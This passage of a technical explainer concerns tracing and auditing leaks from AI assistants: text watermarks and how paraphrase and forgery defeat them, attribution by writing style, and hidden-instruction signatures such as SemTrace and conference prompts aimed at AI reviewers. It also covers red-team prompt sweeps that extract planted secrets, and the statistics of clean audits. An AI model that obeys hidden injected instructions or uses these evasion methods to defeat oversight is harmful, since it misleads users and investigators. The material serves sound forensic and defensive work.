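If half the vocabulary is on the green list, an unmarked answer of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green ones, with a standard deviation of √50, or about 7.1. An answer with 130 green tokens therefore has a *z* of 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2. An unmarked text would have less than one chance in 50,000 of scoring this high. A detector with a common threshold of 4 would report a watermark.

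The same writing can fail the test if the investigator has only part of it, or if somebody has pasted it into a longer text:

| Text | Tokens | Green tokens | *z* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole answer | 200 | 130 | 4.2 |
| A short excerpt | 25 | 16 | 1.4 |
| The whole answer inside an unmarked article | 1,000 | 530 | 1.9 |

The excerpt has almost the same share of green tokens as the full answer, but about 11% of unmarked 25-token texts would have at least 16 green tokens. The excerpt would need 23 green tokens out of 25 to reach the threshold of *z* = 4. A text with 65% green tokens must be about 178 tokens long to reach it. This length requirement is a problem for leak investigations because a leaked secret can be as short as one sentence.

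For the long article, the investigator can test each passage separately. This recovers the signal, but running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. With a threshold of 4, each unmarked passage has a false-positive rate of about 0.003%, so testing 1,000 of them has about a 3% chance of producing at least one false alarm.

### SynthID-Text

Google's SynthID-Text uses a tournament instead of green and red lists. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) explains it with a three-round example. The model draws eight candidates for the next token, with repeats allowed. Suppose the sentence so far is "The sale will" and the candidates are "reduce" four times, "cut" three times and "lower" once. The secret key and the preceding four tokens determine three scoring functions, each of which gives every word a 0 or a 1. The software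 pairs the candidates at random and keeps the word in each pair that scores higher on the first function, breaking ties at random. The four winners compete in a second round under the second function, and the remaining two compete under the third to decide which word the model writes.

A detector with the key recomputes the scores of every token in a text and averages them. Unmarked text should average about 0.5. Marked text averages higher because the tournament tends to select tokens that score 1. In the first round, if the two tokens in a pair differ, the winner scores 1 three-quarters of the time, since it scores 0 only when both do. If the two tokens are the same, the winner scores 1 only half the time and the comparison adds no signal. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds. More rounds give more evidence per token, although later rounds add less.

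For this reason the watermark is weakest where the model has little choice of words. If the sentence so far is "The company buying the Leeds factory is", probably all eight candidates are "Norvale". Android Authority reports that Anthropic made the same point about its own watermark, using the example of a sentence naming Newton's *Principia*, where only "Mathematica" can come next. Code also has less room for a watermark, and in a proofread text only the corrections carry it. Names, amounts and dates are often the restricted part of a leak, so the watermark is mostly in the words around them.

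Text that the assistant copied may have no watermark. SynthID-Text can leave a token unwatermarked when the few tokens before it have already occurred in the same order, which helps preserve the quality of the writing. The standard version looks for repeats only in what the model has written. *Watermark Claims Under Test* (Desyatirikov, 2026) describes a variant that also counts the prompt as earlier text. This variant left copied passages unmarked while marking the rest. If a provider used it, a paragraph that its assistant quoted word for word from a retrieved file would look unmarked. Desyatirikov demonstrated the effect on an open model and does not claim that any commercial assistant works this way.

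### Which assistants carry a watermark

Google adopted SynthID-Text for Gemini after comparing user feedback on nearly 20 million responses, and Anthropic also uses a version of it. According to Anthropic's *Machine-readable marks in Claude-generated content*, Claude models launched on or after 2 August 2026 support marking from the start, and the company is adding it to older ones. Desyatirikov found that Anthropic's list of marked models left out Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 on 23 September but included both by 8 November. A negative test on an answer that Haiku 4.5 wrote in September would therefore not be evidence that the text came from elsewhere. An investigator needs the model version and date from the audit log before drawing a conclusion.

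The investigator also needs a detector. Anthropic promised one in August, but on 20 November Stellman (2026) reported in *Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* that most people still could not test for the watermark. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026), a survey of security threats, notes that providers have no common standard, so someone with an anonymous text may have to ask each company separately. If a provider uses one key for all its customers, a positive result identifies the provider's model but not which customer's assistant produced the text.

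Desyatirikov tried to detect a watermark without the key, using a published test that looks for the watermark's effect on a model's choices. The test asks the model to copy a string of digits and then pick one of four fruits. If the model is watermarked, the digits should affect its choice in a consistent way. The test worked on a small local model, but in ten initial configurations it detected no watermark in Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic says is watermarked.

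A redesigned test found an effect on Fable and none on two Claude models that were then unmarked. But Fable had refused 44% of the requests, more often for some digits than for others, so the result was inconclusive under the rules Desyatirikov had set beforehand. An unmarked open model also showed an effect of similar size. However, one of the two comparison models showed a similar effect after Anthropic began marking it, which supports the watermark as the explanation. The test needed thousands of responses from a model that the investigator could question freely, so it can't be run on a leaked text of a few paragraphs.

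### Paraphrased and short texts

Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, tested watermarks as possible court evidence. They generated 30 marked texts with each of three methods: a green list, a version called Unigram whose green list never changes, and an open-source implementation of SynthID-Text. They then had a small language model paraphrase the texts and kept only the paraphrases that stayed close to the original meaning.

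| Method | Marked texts detected before any change | Paraphrases of detected texts that lost the watermark | Unmarked texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 9 of 30 | 100 of 100 | 0 of 237 |
| Unigram | 5 of 30 | 41 of 41 | 0 of 237 |
| SynthID-Text | 6 of 30 | 58 of 59 | 10 of 184 |

The texts were only 50 tokens long, which explains most of the failures to detect watermarks in unaltered text. At that length, a green-list detector with a threshold of 4 needs about 40 green tokens if half the vocabulary is green. The paraphrase figures are less precise than they look because the 100 green-list paraphrases came from at most nine texts. SynthID-Text's 5.4% false-positive rate is worrying for anyone accused because of a detection, but it comes from one open-source detector at one threshold, and Google's own detector may do better.

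Tests on longer texts show that detection works well until somebody rewrites the text. *SAMark* (2026) reports that detectors set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts found SynthID-Text in at least 99% of unaltered samples, but in only 23% to 53% after various attacks. Tamim and Khan cite similar results from WaterPark, a 2025 benchmark, in which detection of SynthID-Text fell from 99.8% to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and to 23.2% after translation. A single rewrite by ChatGPT reduced detection to below 30% for all ten methods in the benchmark.

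*SAMark* proposes a watermark based on the meaning of passages rather than on individual tokens, and its detection rate stayed almost constant as the text was rewritten more heavily. Such methods may eventually help, but an investigator has to work with the watermark the provider chose before the leak.

### Forged watermarks

A watermark is spread across the whole text, so it doesn't protect any particular word from being changed. Suppose somebody replaces "Norvale" with the name of another company in the 200-token answer with 130 green tokens. If the name is one token, the change affects the score of that token and the next, and *z* stays at about 4.2. The altered answer would still test as the assistant's work, although the assistant never named that company. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives an example in which reversing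 the sentiment of a marked text lowered its detection score only from 0.95 to 0.85.

An attacker can also imitate a watermark without the key. *RLSpoofer* (2026) trained a small model on 100 pairs of texts to rewrite ordinary text so that it appeared to carry a PF-Watermark, and the model succeeded 62% of the time. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes a trade-off in which a watermark that survives heavy editing also survives malicious editing.

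A company accused of a leak because of a watermarked text should compare that text with its assistant's saved answers. If the watermark is genuine but the secret appears in none of them, someone may have added the secret to the text later.

### Recognizing an assistant without a watermark

An assistant's writing habits can also identify it. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026), in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, trained a classifier on word choice, punctuation and the length of replies. From a few turns of conversation, it identified the model from among six with 98% accuracy, and it told two sizes of the same open model apart with 95% accuracy. However, the classifier must choose one of the six, so it would presumably misattribute text written by any other model.

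Two companies can build different assistants on the same model by giving it different system instructions. To tell such assistants apart, White and colleagues also trained a program that scores how likely two conversations are to come from the same assistant. It needs no earlier examples from either assistant. They trained it on 15 sets of instructions and tested it on five others, always comparing assistants built on the same model, which is the hardest case.

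The measure of performance was AUC, the probability that a matching pair of conversations gets a higher score than a non-matching pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The AUC was 0.77 with one pair of conversations, 0.83 with five conversations per assistant, and 0.94 with 50.

Those figures are useful for narrowing a search but weak as proof. At one setting with 50 conversations, the program recognized 76% of matching assistants and wrongly matched 7.3% of the others. If a company had 20 assistants on the same model and one was the source of a leak, the program would wrongly match one or two of the other 19 on average. With a single conversation, it would recognize the right assistant only 37% of the time and wrongly match 9.5% of the others.

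The method is more robust to rewriting than a token watermark. In a separate test with one model, paraphrasing every reply reduced the AUC by 0.10, but comparing ten pairs of conversations still gave an AUC of 0.94. The method also worked on five real airline chatbots, with an AUC of 0.87 from one pair of conversations after the researchers removed airline names and travel details. On real conversations with suspected scammers, the AUC was 0.81 after the researchers removed messages repeated between conversations.

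The program also performed worse with less text. Its AUC was 0.69 when it was given only an assistant's first reply, compared with 0.87 for three replies, so a leaked answer forwarded on its own provides little evidence. An organization with many transcripts could also use the method to check whether a vendor changed an assistant without announcing it between a leak and investigators' attempt to reproduce it.

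### SemTrace: a signature made of true facts

None of these methods identifies the document behind a leaked text. The document's owner usually doesn't control the model that reads it, so they can't change how that model picks words. *SEMTRACE* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) puts the signature in the document instead. It was designed for peer review, where a conference sends a confidential manuscript to a reviewer and may want to know whether the reviewer gave it to an AI model.

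SemTrace first extracts short factual statements from the document, each with a supporting quotation. It drops near-duplicates and statements that could sway the reader's opinion. A model then writes eight ordinary reviews of the unmarked paper, and SemTrace favors facts that rarely appear in them, because a fact that every review mentions would not be evidence of the watermark. It selects 24 facts and arranges them in 12 pairs.

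The protected copy gets a codeword of six zeros and six ones, which selects one fact from each pair. Invisible text on the last page of the PDF contains instructions for any AI reviewer to include the selected facts in specified parts of its review, without mentioning the signature or changing its opinion of the paper. Every statement about the paper in the review can still be true, because the signature consists only of which facts are included.

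To check a review, SemTrace uses a small language model trained to judge entailment, or whether one statement follows from another. The model compares each of the 24 facts with every two-sentence stretch of the review. If one fact in a pair has clear support and the other doesn't, SemTrace reads the pair as a 0 or a 1. If neither has support, both have strong support, or their levels of support are too close to separate, SemTrace treats the position as an erasure and ignores it.

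Here is how it might look with four pairs from the report on the Leeds factory. The facts and entailment scores are invented.

| Fact 0 | Fact 1 | Codeword | Entailment scores | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The factory opened in 1987 | It employs 412 people | 1 | 0.04 and 0.96 | 1, a match |
| Norvale first made contact in May | Norvale owns two other sites | 0 | 0.93 and 0.06 | 0, a match |
| The site covers nine acres | The lease ends in 2031 | 0 | 0.20 and 0.15 | Erasure |
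| The board met twice in January | Two directors opposed the price | 1 | 0.88 and 0.10 | 0, a mismatch |

If *O* is the number of positions that are not erasures and *M* the number of those that match the codeword, the score is matches minus mismatches:

*M* − (*O* − *M*) = 2*M* − *O*

In the example, *O* is 3 and *M* is 2, so the score is 1. With 12 pairs, the score ranges from −12 to 12. SemTrace assigns a fixed score of −13 to any text with fewer than eight readable positions, so that it can't pass on two or three chance matches.

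Zhang, Zeng and colleagues tested the method on papers from the machine learning conferences ICML 2023 and ICLR 2024. They had an AI model review protected and unprotected copies of each paper. They then had the reviews of protected copies paraphrased, either neutrally or by a model told that the text might contain an unknown watermark.

| Reviews | AUC, ICML | AUC, ICLR | Detected, ICML | Detected, ICLR |
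|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1.000 | 0.990 | 100% | 98% |
| Neutral paraphrase | 0.880 | 0.960 | 68% | 92% |
| Paraphrase by a model warned of a watermark | 0.990 | 0.980 | 98% | 94% |

There were no false positives at the threshold used, though it was chosen on the same data. Oddly, the warned model did less damage than the neutral one. The warned model didn't know the facts or the codeword, so this doesn't show how well SemTrace would work against someone who did. The percentages are consistent with only about 50 protected reviews per conference, and the paper describes the results as preliminary.

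The codeword also contributes less to the near-perfect scores than it seems to. Reviews of unprotected papers had fewer than two readable positions on average, so nearly all of them got the automatic −13. The test shows that a review written from a protected copy mentions far more of the chosen facts than a review of an unprotected paper does. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues compared each review with a single codeword, so the test doesn't directly show that SemTrace can tell one recipient's copy from another's.

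Tracing recipients should be possible in principle, because at least 99% of the readable positions in unchanged reviews matched the codeword. The company would need to choose codewords that differ in many positions. If two recipients' codewords differ in only two, a review that matches its own codeword at all 12 positions scores 12 against that codeword and 8 against the other, and a few erasures could hide the difference. With opposite codewords, the scores would be 12 and −12.

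SemTrace is better suited to long summaries and reports than to most conversational leaks. A reviewer's report of 400 to 1,200 words with fixed sections has room for 12 unusual facts, but an answer to "Who is buying the factory?" does not.

### Hidden instructions in practice

Conferences have already used a simpler version on real reviewers. In *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026), the organizers of ICML 2026 describe hiding an instruction in every submitted paper that told an AI model to include two phrases in its review. They drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any particular pair was less than one in ten billion.

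The search flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 people who had agreed not to use language models. A person checked each one in case the reviewer had only mentioned finding the hidden text. The organizers estimated the chance of wrongly flagging even one review at 0.0001, and they rejected 497 papers submitted by reviewers who had broken the rule. They acknowledge that the method was easy to get around and publicly known for most of the reviewing period, so it may have caught only people who pasted a model's output without much editing.

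NeurIPS 2026 prohibited reviewers from uploading papers to chatbots because doing so breaches confidentiality, so its use of hidden prompts closely resembles a leak audit. According to The Transmitter's *Scientists decry conference's use of hidden prompts to snare AI peer reviews* (2026), the conference hid instructions to include phrases such as "The claims of the paper", which a person could easily write unprompted. One reviewer saw the instructions after converting a PDF to a Word document, thought the authors had planted them, and at first rejected the paper. An employee who found similar text in a company document might reasonably report it as an attack.

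A hidden instruction in a document is a prompt injection, whatever its purpose. SemTrace and the conference method both rely on the model following text that the user never sees, and developers are trying to train models not to do that. In the ICML organizers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instructions over 80% of the time. A model with better defenses might rarely follow them, and the signature would then disappear from its output even if the document stayed the same. Software that scans for injections might also remove the instruction or flag the document as hostile. An organization that relies on hidden instructions would have to retest them whenever a model changes.

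### Invisible characters and generated decoys

Another approach hides an identifier in a document's text without giving the model any instructions. *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* describes two versions. In an existing document, software can replace ordinary spaces with identical-looking ones, insert zero-width characters, and swap Latin letters for Cyrillic ones that look the same. Alternatively, a small language model can write a decoy document whose word choices encode the identifier, and which also contains the zero-width and Cyrillic characters.

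An AI provider, or a server through which a company routes its staff's requests, looks for these identifiers in incoming text before the model reads it. The researchers put 100 documents of each kind through several treatments and counted how many identifiers they could still recover:

| Treatment | Marked existing document | Generated decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Copying, pasting and reflowing | 100% | 99% |
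| Standard clean-up of characters and spaces | 100% | 99% |
| Deliberate removal of suspicious characters | 0% | 97% |
| Paraphrase by a language model | 0% | 0% |

The last row means that the mark identifies a document given to an assistant, but usually can't identify it from the assistant's output. For example, the provider can recognize a marked contract that an employee pastes into a chatbot, but nobody can recognize the contract from a summary the chatbot writes in new words.

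After a leak, the saved prompt or attachment is therefore the place to look for the marks, provided that the logging software kept the original characters. Software that normalizes text could destroy some of the marks. A longer decoy won't help if the employee used a model on their own computer, because no provider or company server would have a record of the prompt.

Adding more marks can make a watermark harder to recover. When the researchers added altered spaces to the decoys, recovery after deliberate removal of characters fell from 97% to 0%, because cleaning up the spaces damaged the text that the decoder needed to read the word choices.

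A related method tests whether a model was trained on particular documents. In *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique*, Li, Eichler and colleagues (2026) insert a sequence of invisible characters into a document collection, then give the suspected model the first half of the sequence to see whether it produces the rest. The owner picks the sequence at random from, say, 20 candidates and keeps the other 19 for comparison. If the model never saw the documents, there is at most a 1 in 20 chance that it completes the inserted sequence better than all the others.

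The method detected 96.7% of trained models with no false positives in tests on two open models with 7 billion parameters. It assumes that nobody deliberately strips the marks. It could help test a suspicion like that of the game developer whose unreleased character turned up in Gemini, but only if he had marked his document beforehand. Even then, a positive result would show that the model had trained on the document, not that it had revealed the character's name to anyone.

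### Watermarks for retrieval databases

A company may also suspect that somebody copied its whole document collection and built another assistant on it. The company can't inspect the other assistant's database, but it can ask that assistant questions. The watermark then has to remain recognizable in the answers after the assistant retrieves and rewrites the text.

*Making Theft Useless* (2026) reviews several watermarks for tracing leaked text. WARD rewrites the documents with a green-list watermark so that an assistant's answers may keep some of the excess green tokens. Like other token watermarks, it is vulnerable to paraphrase. RAG-WM instead adds invented relationships between named things, which an assistant can reword without losing.

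*Who Stole Your Data?* (2025) also uses content as the watermark. A language model adds several linked statements to a document and writes a question that a reader can answer only by combining those statements with the original text. An assistant that answers it correctly has probably read the marked version.

*SentinelRAG* (2026) watermarks a document collection by adding whole documents about plausible but fictitious subjects. It was tested with four language models on collections of 2,900 to 8.8 million documents. Rewriting the documents, deleting those the assistant seldom retrieved, and searching for anomalies all failed to remove the watermark without substantially damaging the collection.

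Questions about fictitious subjects can give strong evidence because a guess is unlikely to be right. Suppose the owner asks 20 such questions, and an assistant without the documents has a 1% chance of guessing each answer. If the guesses are independent, the chance of getting at least five right is less than one in 500,000. The owner has to keep the questions and answers secret, because any assistant with web search could otherwise find the answers without having the documents.

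These watermarks are designed to detect theft of a collection, so they don't help when a real document leaks without the fictitious ones. From correct answers, the owner can infer that the other assistant has the collection, but not who supplied it. To identify the supplier, the owner would have to give each licensee a different set of fictitious documents, much as Elections Alberta put different invented voters in each copy of its list.

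## What does an audit that finds no leak prove?

An audit that finds no leak can be good evidence or almost none, depending on what the auditor checked. An auditor can search saved answers for leaks that already happened, or question the assistant now to see whether it would leak. If a company wants to know whether the assistant told anyone in March about the sale of the Leeds factory, it has to search the answers from March. Asking the assistant about the factory today tests the current model, documents and permissions, any of which may have changed since then.

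### A clean sample of past answers

Suppose people read *n* randomly chosen answers and find no leak. If a share *p* of all answers are leaks, the chance of a clean sample is about (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the leak rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If an audit finds no leak in a random sample of n answers, the 95% upper confidence limit on the leak rate is about 3/n. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand. With 3,000 clean answers the limit is 0.1%, so an archive of one million answers could still contain about 1,000 leaks.

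The limit is not an estimate of the number of leaks, which may be zero. The probability that there were fewer than 1,000 leaks depends on how likely leaks were before the audit, so the limit doesn't mean that this probability is 95%.

Veterinarians face the same problem when a country wants to show that its cattle are free of an infection. Meletis, Conrady and colleagues (2024), in *Review state-of-the-art of output-based methodological approaches...*, explain that absolute proof would require a perfect test on every animal. Surveyors instead choose a "design prevalence", a low infection rate that the survey should be able to detect, and calculate the chance that the survey would have found the infection if it were present at that rate.

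An auditor might test whether an archive of a million answers contains 100 leaks. If it does, a random sample of 3,000 answers has only a 26% chance of including any of them. If the auditor initially considered 100 leaks and no leaks equally likely, finding no leak in that sample would lower the probability of 100 leaks only from 50% to 43%. Finding no leak in a random sample of 30,000 answers would lower it to about 5%, but reading them would take 1,000 hours at two minutes each. If the archive contained a single leak, the auditor would have to read 950,000 answers for a 95% chance of finding it.

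The rule of three also assumes that the answers are independent. Answers from the same conversation tend to be alike, so reading ten answers from each of 300 conversations is less informative than reading 3,000 unrelated ones. Stevenson (2021), in *Sample Size Estimation in Veterinary Epidemiologic Research*, gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

*D* = 1 + (*b* − 1)*ρ*

Here *b* is the number of answers from each conversation and *ρ* is the correlation between them. If *ρ* is 0.2, *D* is 2.8, and the 3,000 answers are equivalent to about 1,070 independent ones. The archive could then contain about 2,800 leaks.

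### Allowing for a detector's mistakes

A detector can read far more answers than people can, but it misses some leaks. Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Noisy but Valid*, relate the share of flagged answers to recall *r* and the false-positive rate *f* in the same way as the earlier formula for estimating the share of leaks. If people check every flag and correctly reject the false ones, *f* is in effect zero and the share of confirmed leaks is *rp*. When they confirm none, the upper limit becomes

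*p* ≈ 3/(*nr*)

For an archive of a million answers, this gives:

| Detector's recall | Leaks still possible after 3,000 clean answers | After 100,000 clean answers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,000 | 30 |
| 90% | 1,100 | 33 |
| 50% | 2,000 | 60 |
| 10% | 10,000 | 300 |

*REal-time Assessment of Community Transmission (REACT) of SARS-CoV-2 virus*, the protocol for an English COVID-19 survey, makes the same correction. It assumes that a test detects 65% of infections and calculates that 476 negative tests in one area rule out a prevalence above 1.2%. The formula above gives 1.0%, probably because the protocol used a stricter, two-sided limit.

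Recall is itself an estimate. The judge in the earlier example found 95 of 100 planted leaks, but a cautious auditor would assume a recall of 89%, the bottom of the likely range. Feng and colleagues build this uncertainty into the threshold for passing a model. In their comparison, every practical method was worse at recognizing a safe model than an ideal method that knew the judge's error rates exactly.

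A detector that finds 95% of verbatim leaks and no implied ones places no limit at all on the number of implied leaks.

Running the detector over the whole archive removes the sampling error. If the archive contains two leaks, a detector with 95% recall has only a 0.25% chance of missing both, provided the misses are independent. They may well not be, since the detector can miss two similarly worded leaks for the same reason. People would also have to reject every false flag before calling the archive clean.

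### Sampling where leaks are likely

An auditor can learn much more from the same reading time by sampling answers for which the assistant opened a sensitive file. Suppose the audit log identifies 20,000 such answers among the million. If people read a random 3,000 of them and find no leak, the 0.1% upper limit applies to those 20,000 answers and equals about 20 leaks.

The auditor gives up any upper limit on how many of the other 980,000 answers contain leaks, since information could have leaked from somewhere other than a logged file. Meletis and colleagues describe the equivalent in animal health as risk-based sampling, which concentrates testing on the groups most likely to be infected. Stevenson notes that the surveyor needs an estimate of how much riskier each group is to draw a conclusion about the whole population from such a sample.

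The limit for the whole archive depends heavily on that estimate. It is about 22 leaks if the 20,000 answers contain 90% of all leaks, and about 200 if they contain 10%. The auditor can't find out which share is right by reading more of the 20,000. The auditor can also read a smaller random sample of the remaining answers. If 1,000 of them were read and all were clean, the rest could still contain about 2,900 leaks, but a sample of that size would probably reveal a widespread problem that the log had missed.

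### Questioning the assistant now

Feng and Stiller measured how often a limited set of test prompts misses a known leak. They planted their fictitious codes in two open models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, and then trained them to refuse requests for the codes. Eight secrets, two models and three levels of refusal training made 48 secret-model pairs.

For each secret, the researchers wrote and ran a prompt for every combination of eight role descriptions, eight requests, eight answer formats and eight kinds of contextual pressure, 4,096 (8⁴) prompts in all. In 30 of the 48 pairs, at least one prompt got the model to reveal the secret. The number of leaking prompts in those pairs ranged from one to 722.

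An auditor who picked 256 of the 4,096 prompts at random would miss every leak in an expected 41% of the 30 leaking pairs. Most of the misses come from 13 pairs with seven or fewer leaking prompts:

| Leaking prompts among 4,096 | Chance that 256 random prompts miss them all | Prompts needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 3,892 |
| 7 | 64% | 1,426 |
| 20 | 27% | 569 |

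If all 256 prompts were clean, the 95% upper limit would still allow 46 leaking prompts.

Choosing prompts more cleverly didn't solve this. Feng and Stiller also tested a method that favored prompts similar to those that had already leaked. With 256 prompts, it typically found 28% of a pair's leaking prompts, compared with an expected 6% for random choice. But it found no leaks in 43% of the leaking pairs, because until it found a first leak, it had no leaking prompt to compare others with.

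Even an audit that runs all 4,096 prompts tests only those prompts. In a separate experiment, Feng and Stiller ran an automated search that repeatedly rewrote its prompts based on how much of the secret each answer contained. The search recovered a secret from one pair that had passed all 4,096 prompts when the model ran them one at a time. These were planted secrets in fairly small models, so 41% is not an estimate for commercial assistants.

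The type of question an auditor asks matters as much as the number of questions. In *ContextLeak*, the strongest defense used GPT-5 to look for sensitive information in each answer and replaced the answer with "None" if it found any. Prompt injections asking for private data revealed nothing about whether a planted record was present, but a query written around the planted string revealed its presence every time. The clean result from the injections was therefore misleading, although the test doesn't show that an attacker could extract an unknown record, because the auditors already knew the string.

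AI companies' own safety tests have the same limits. Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, warn that "zero is not a rate." They cite a test in which one model never misgraded work in 2,800 runs, which still allows a failure rate of about 0.1%. In their own example, they trained a model to write code that compares passwords safely. Two thousand runs typically showed no failures before or after the training, so they needed a few hundred thousand to tell whether it had helped.

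One method of estimating how often a trained model fails takes less computation than measuring the rate directly. It reverses the effect of the training until failures become common, measures the failure rate at that point, and extrapolates back to the trained model. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements. The method needs the model from both before and after the training, along with the probabilities of every possible next token, which a company that rents a hosted assistant usually doesn't have.

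### Why absence is hard to prove

If someone reports that a certain prompt makes a model leak a secret, an auditor can run the prompt and look for the secret in the answer. To prove that no prompt makes the model leak it, the auditor has to account for every possible prompt, and a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts that are only 20 tokens long.

Feng and Stiller prove that a general shortcut is unlikely to exist. They describe a simple model that treats its prompt as a proposed solution to a logic puzzle and reveals the secret only if the solution is correct. To prove that this model never leaks, an auditor must prove that the puzzle has no solution, and no known method does this quickly for every large puzzle.

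Deciding whether a leak exists is NP-complete. Anyone can quickly check a proposed leak, but a fast method for deciding every case would also quickly solve thousands of other problems that researchers believe are hard. Deciding that no leak exists is co-NP-complete, which is the same problem with the answers reversed. Unless NP equals co-NP, which most theorists doubt, no proof system can give auditors a short, quickly checkable proof for every leak-free model.

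These results assume that the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt. If its answers vary randomly and the rule allows a small risk of a leak, certification is harder still, because the auditor also has to work out the probability of a leak for each prompt.

The theorems describe the worst case, so they don't show that any particular assistant is hard to certify. Some restricted cases are much easier:

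- An auditor can run every prompt on a short list, as Feng and Stiller did. This also works for a fixed prompt to which a user can add only a few words.
- If a leak depends only on whether a weighted sum of independent yes-or-no features of the prompt reaches a threshold, the auditor can check just the combination with the highest sum.
- For a simplified language model that combines nearby words and then pools the results once across the whole prompt, Feng and Stiller give a fast exact method. Adding a second step that pools the whole prompt makes the problem hard again, and real models have many such steps.
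- Trusted software can check every answer and replace any leak with a safe reply. This guarantees that no answer fails the check, whatever the prompt.

The output filter is the most practical of these for a company, but its guarantee covers only leaks that the check recognizes.

### Replaying an old prompt

If an investigator reruns a suspicious prompt because the original answer wasn't saved, a clean reply is weak evidence that the original was clean. The provider may have updated the model since then, and someone may have edited the documents or corrected their permissions. The assistant may also retrieve different files if the investigator uses a different account.

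Most assistants generate text partly at random, so replaying a prompt may not reproduce a leak even if nothing has changed. If a prompt causes a leak 5% of the time, ten replays have a 60% chance of all being clean. The investigator would need 59 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the leak at least once.

Setting the temperature to zero makes the model always choose the most probable token, but this often doesn't remove all the variation in its answers. *The Token Not Taken* (2026) explains that a server processes several users' requests together, and the size of the batch can change the order of its arithmetic. The rounding then differs slightly, which can change one token and, as a result, the rest of the answer.

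*Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) measured these differences on several types of processor. The differences had a negligible effect on tokens that the model was almost certain to choose or reject, and a significant effect on those with a probability between 20% and 80%.

Feng and Stiller ran their prompts in batches of eight and again one at a time, with the models always choosing the most probable token. They found 2,489 leaks in the batched run and 2,485 in the one-at-a-time run, but of the 2,658 prompts that leaked in at least one run, 342 (13%) leaked in only one. One secret-model pair leaked in the batched run but not in the other. When they repeated the one-at-a-time run in the same order on the same equipment, every answer was identical.

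*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) calls exact repetition an engineering problem that developers can solve, with some loss of speed. But an investigator using a hosted assistant usually can't control how requests are batched. If a replay leaks the fact, it shows that the assistant can disclose it today, but not that it did so in March.

### Wording a negative finding

"No leaks occurred" is almost never a justified conclusion. *Coordinated surveillance system under the One Health approach for cross‐border pathogens*, a guide to disease surveillance in the EU, allows only the conclusion that prevalence is below a chosen threshold, at a stated level of confidence. *Surveillance of Wild Birds for Avian Influenza Virus* recommends that every study with a negative result report the highest prevalence it could have missed. For a leak audit, a finding with invented figures might read:

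From 1 March to 31 May 2026, the assistant gave about 1,040,000 answers in its chat window, and the archive contains 1,000,000 of them. A detector scanned 100,000 of these, chosen at random, and two reviewers checked every answer it flagged. They confirmed no case in which the assistant gave a fact from any of the 40 listed documents to someone outside that document's access list. The detector found 95 of 100 planted leaks in a test. If it catches at least 89% of real leaks, the archive contains at most about 34 such disclosures, at 95% confidence. The audit did not cover tool calls, messages between agents or the about 40,000 answers missing from the archive.

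The missing answers need their own sentence because faults don't always drop entries at random.

Meletis and colleagues recommend fixing the definition of a case, the population, the period and the design prevalence before the survey begins. An auditor who defines a disclosure only after seeing the flagged answers can easily exclude the awkward ones and report a clean result. The planted leaks should also match that definition. If they were all verbatim or paraphrased, the auditor should state that the audit did not measure the detector's recall on implied disclosures.

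An auditor who questioned the assistant would need to report the date, model version, settings, account, and which documents the assistant could access. The auditor would also need to report how they chose the prompts and how many times they ran each one.

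## How long may conversation records be kept, and when must a leak be reported?

Most of the methods described so far depend on saved text, so an investigator would like an organization to keep every prompt, answer and retrieved passage in full for years. But such an archive puts the organization's most sensitive material in one place, next to the names of the people who asked about it. Privacy law also generally requires organizations to delete personal data they no longer need.

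### The 302.ai exposure

302.ai is an intermediary that gives customers access to models from several companies, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews reported that anyone could open one of 302.ai's online storage areas. According to Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files* (2026), the storage area held 17.6 million files totaling 22.72 terabytes.

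Images, video and audio took up nearly all of the space. More than 144,000 files, fewer than 1% of the total, were chat logs. Each log recorded the user's prompt, the assistant's answer, the model, the time and the cost, which are many of the fields an auditor would ask for. Some included home addresses and dates of birth. At least another 26,000 archives held conversation summaries and files people had attached. Several logs came from a sex doll manufacturer's customer-support chatbot, whose users may never have heard of 302.ai.

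Cybernews thought the exposure was probably accidental and found no evidence that criminals had downloaded anything. The lack of evidence is only mildly reassuring, because a download would normally appear in the storage system's access log, which outside researchers usually can't read.

Other archives have leaked in the same way. In 404 Media's *Massive AI Chat App Leaked Millions of Users Private Conversations*, a security researcher reports that he could access 300 million messages from more than 25 million users of the app Chat & Ask AI. The database included users' complete chat histories.

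Deleting text quickly limits this damage, but less so if someone copies the database repeatedly. *Chatbots Leak Data Through Unprotected Server*, in Today's General Counsel, describes a database at the app maker Vyro AI that stored only several days of logs but may have been open for months. If a database keeps seven days of text and stays open for 100 days, someone who copies it once gets a week of conversations, while someone who copies it every week gets about 107 days' worth.

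### What the law requires organizations to keep

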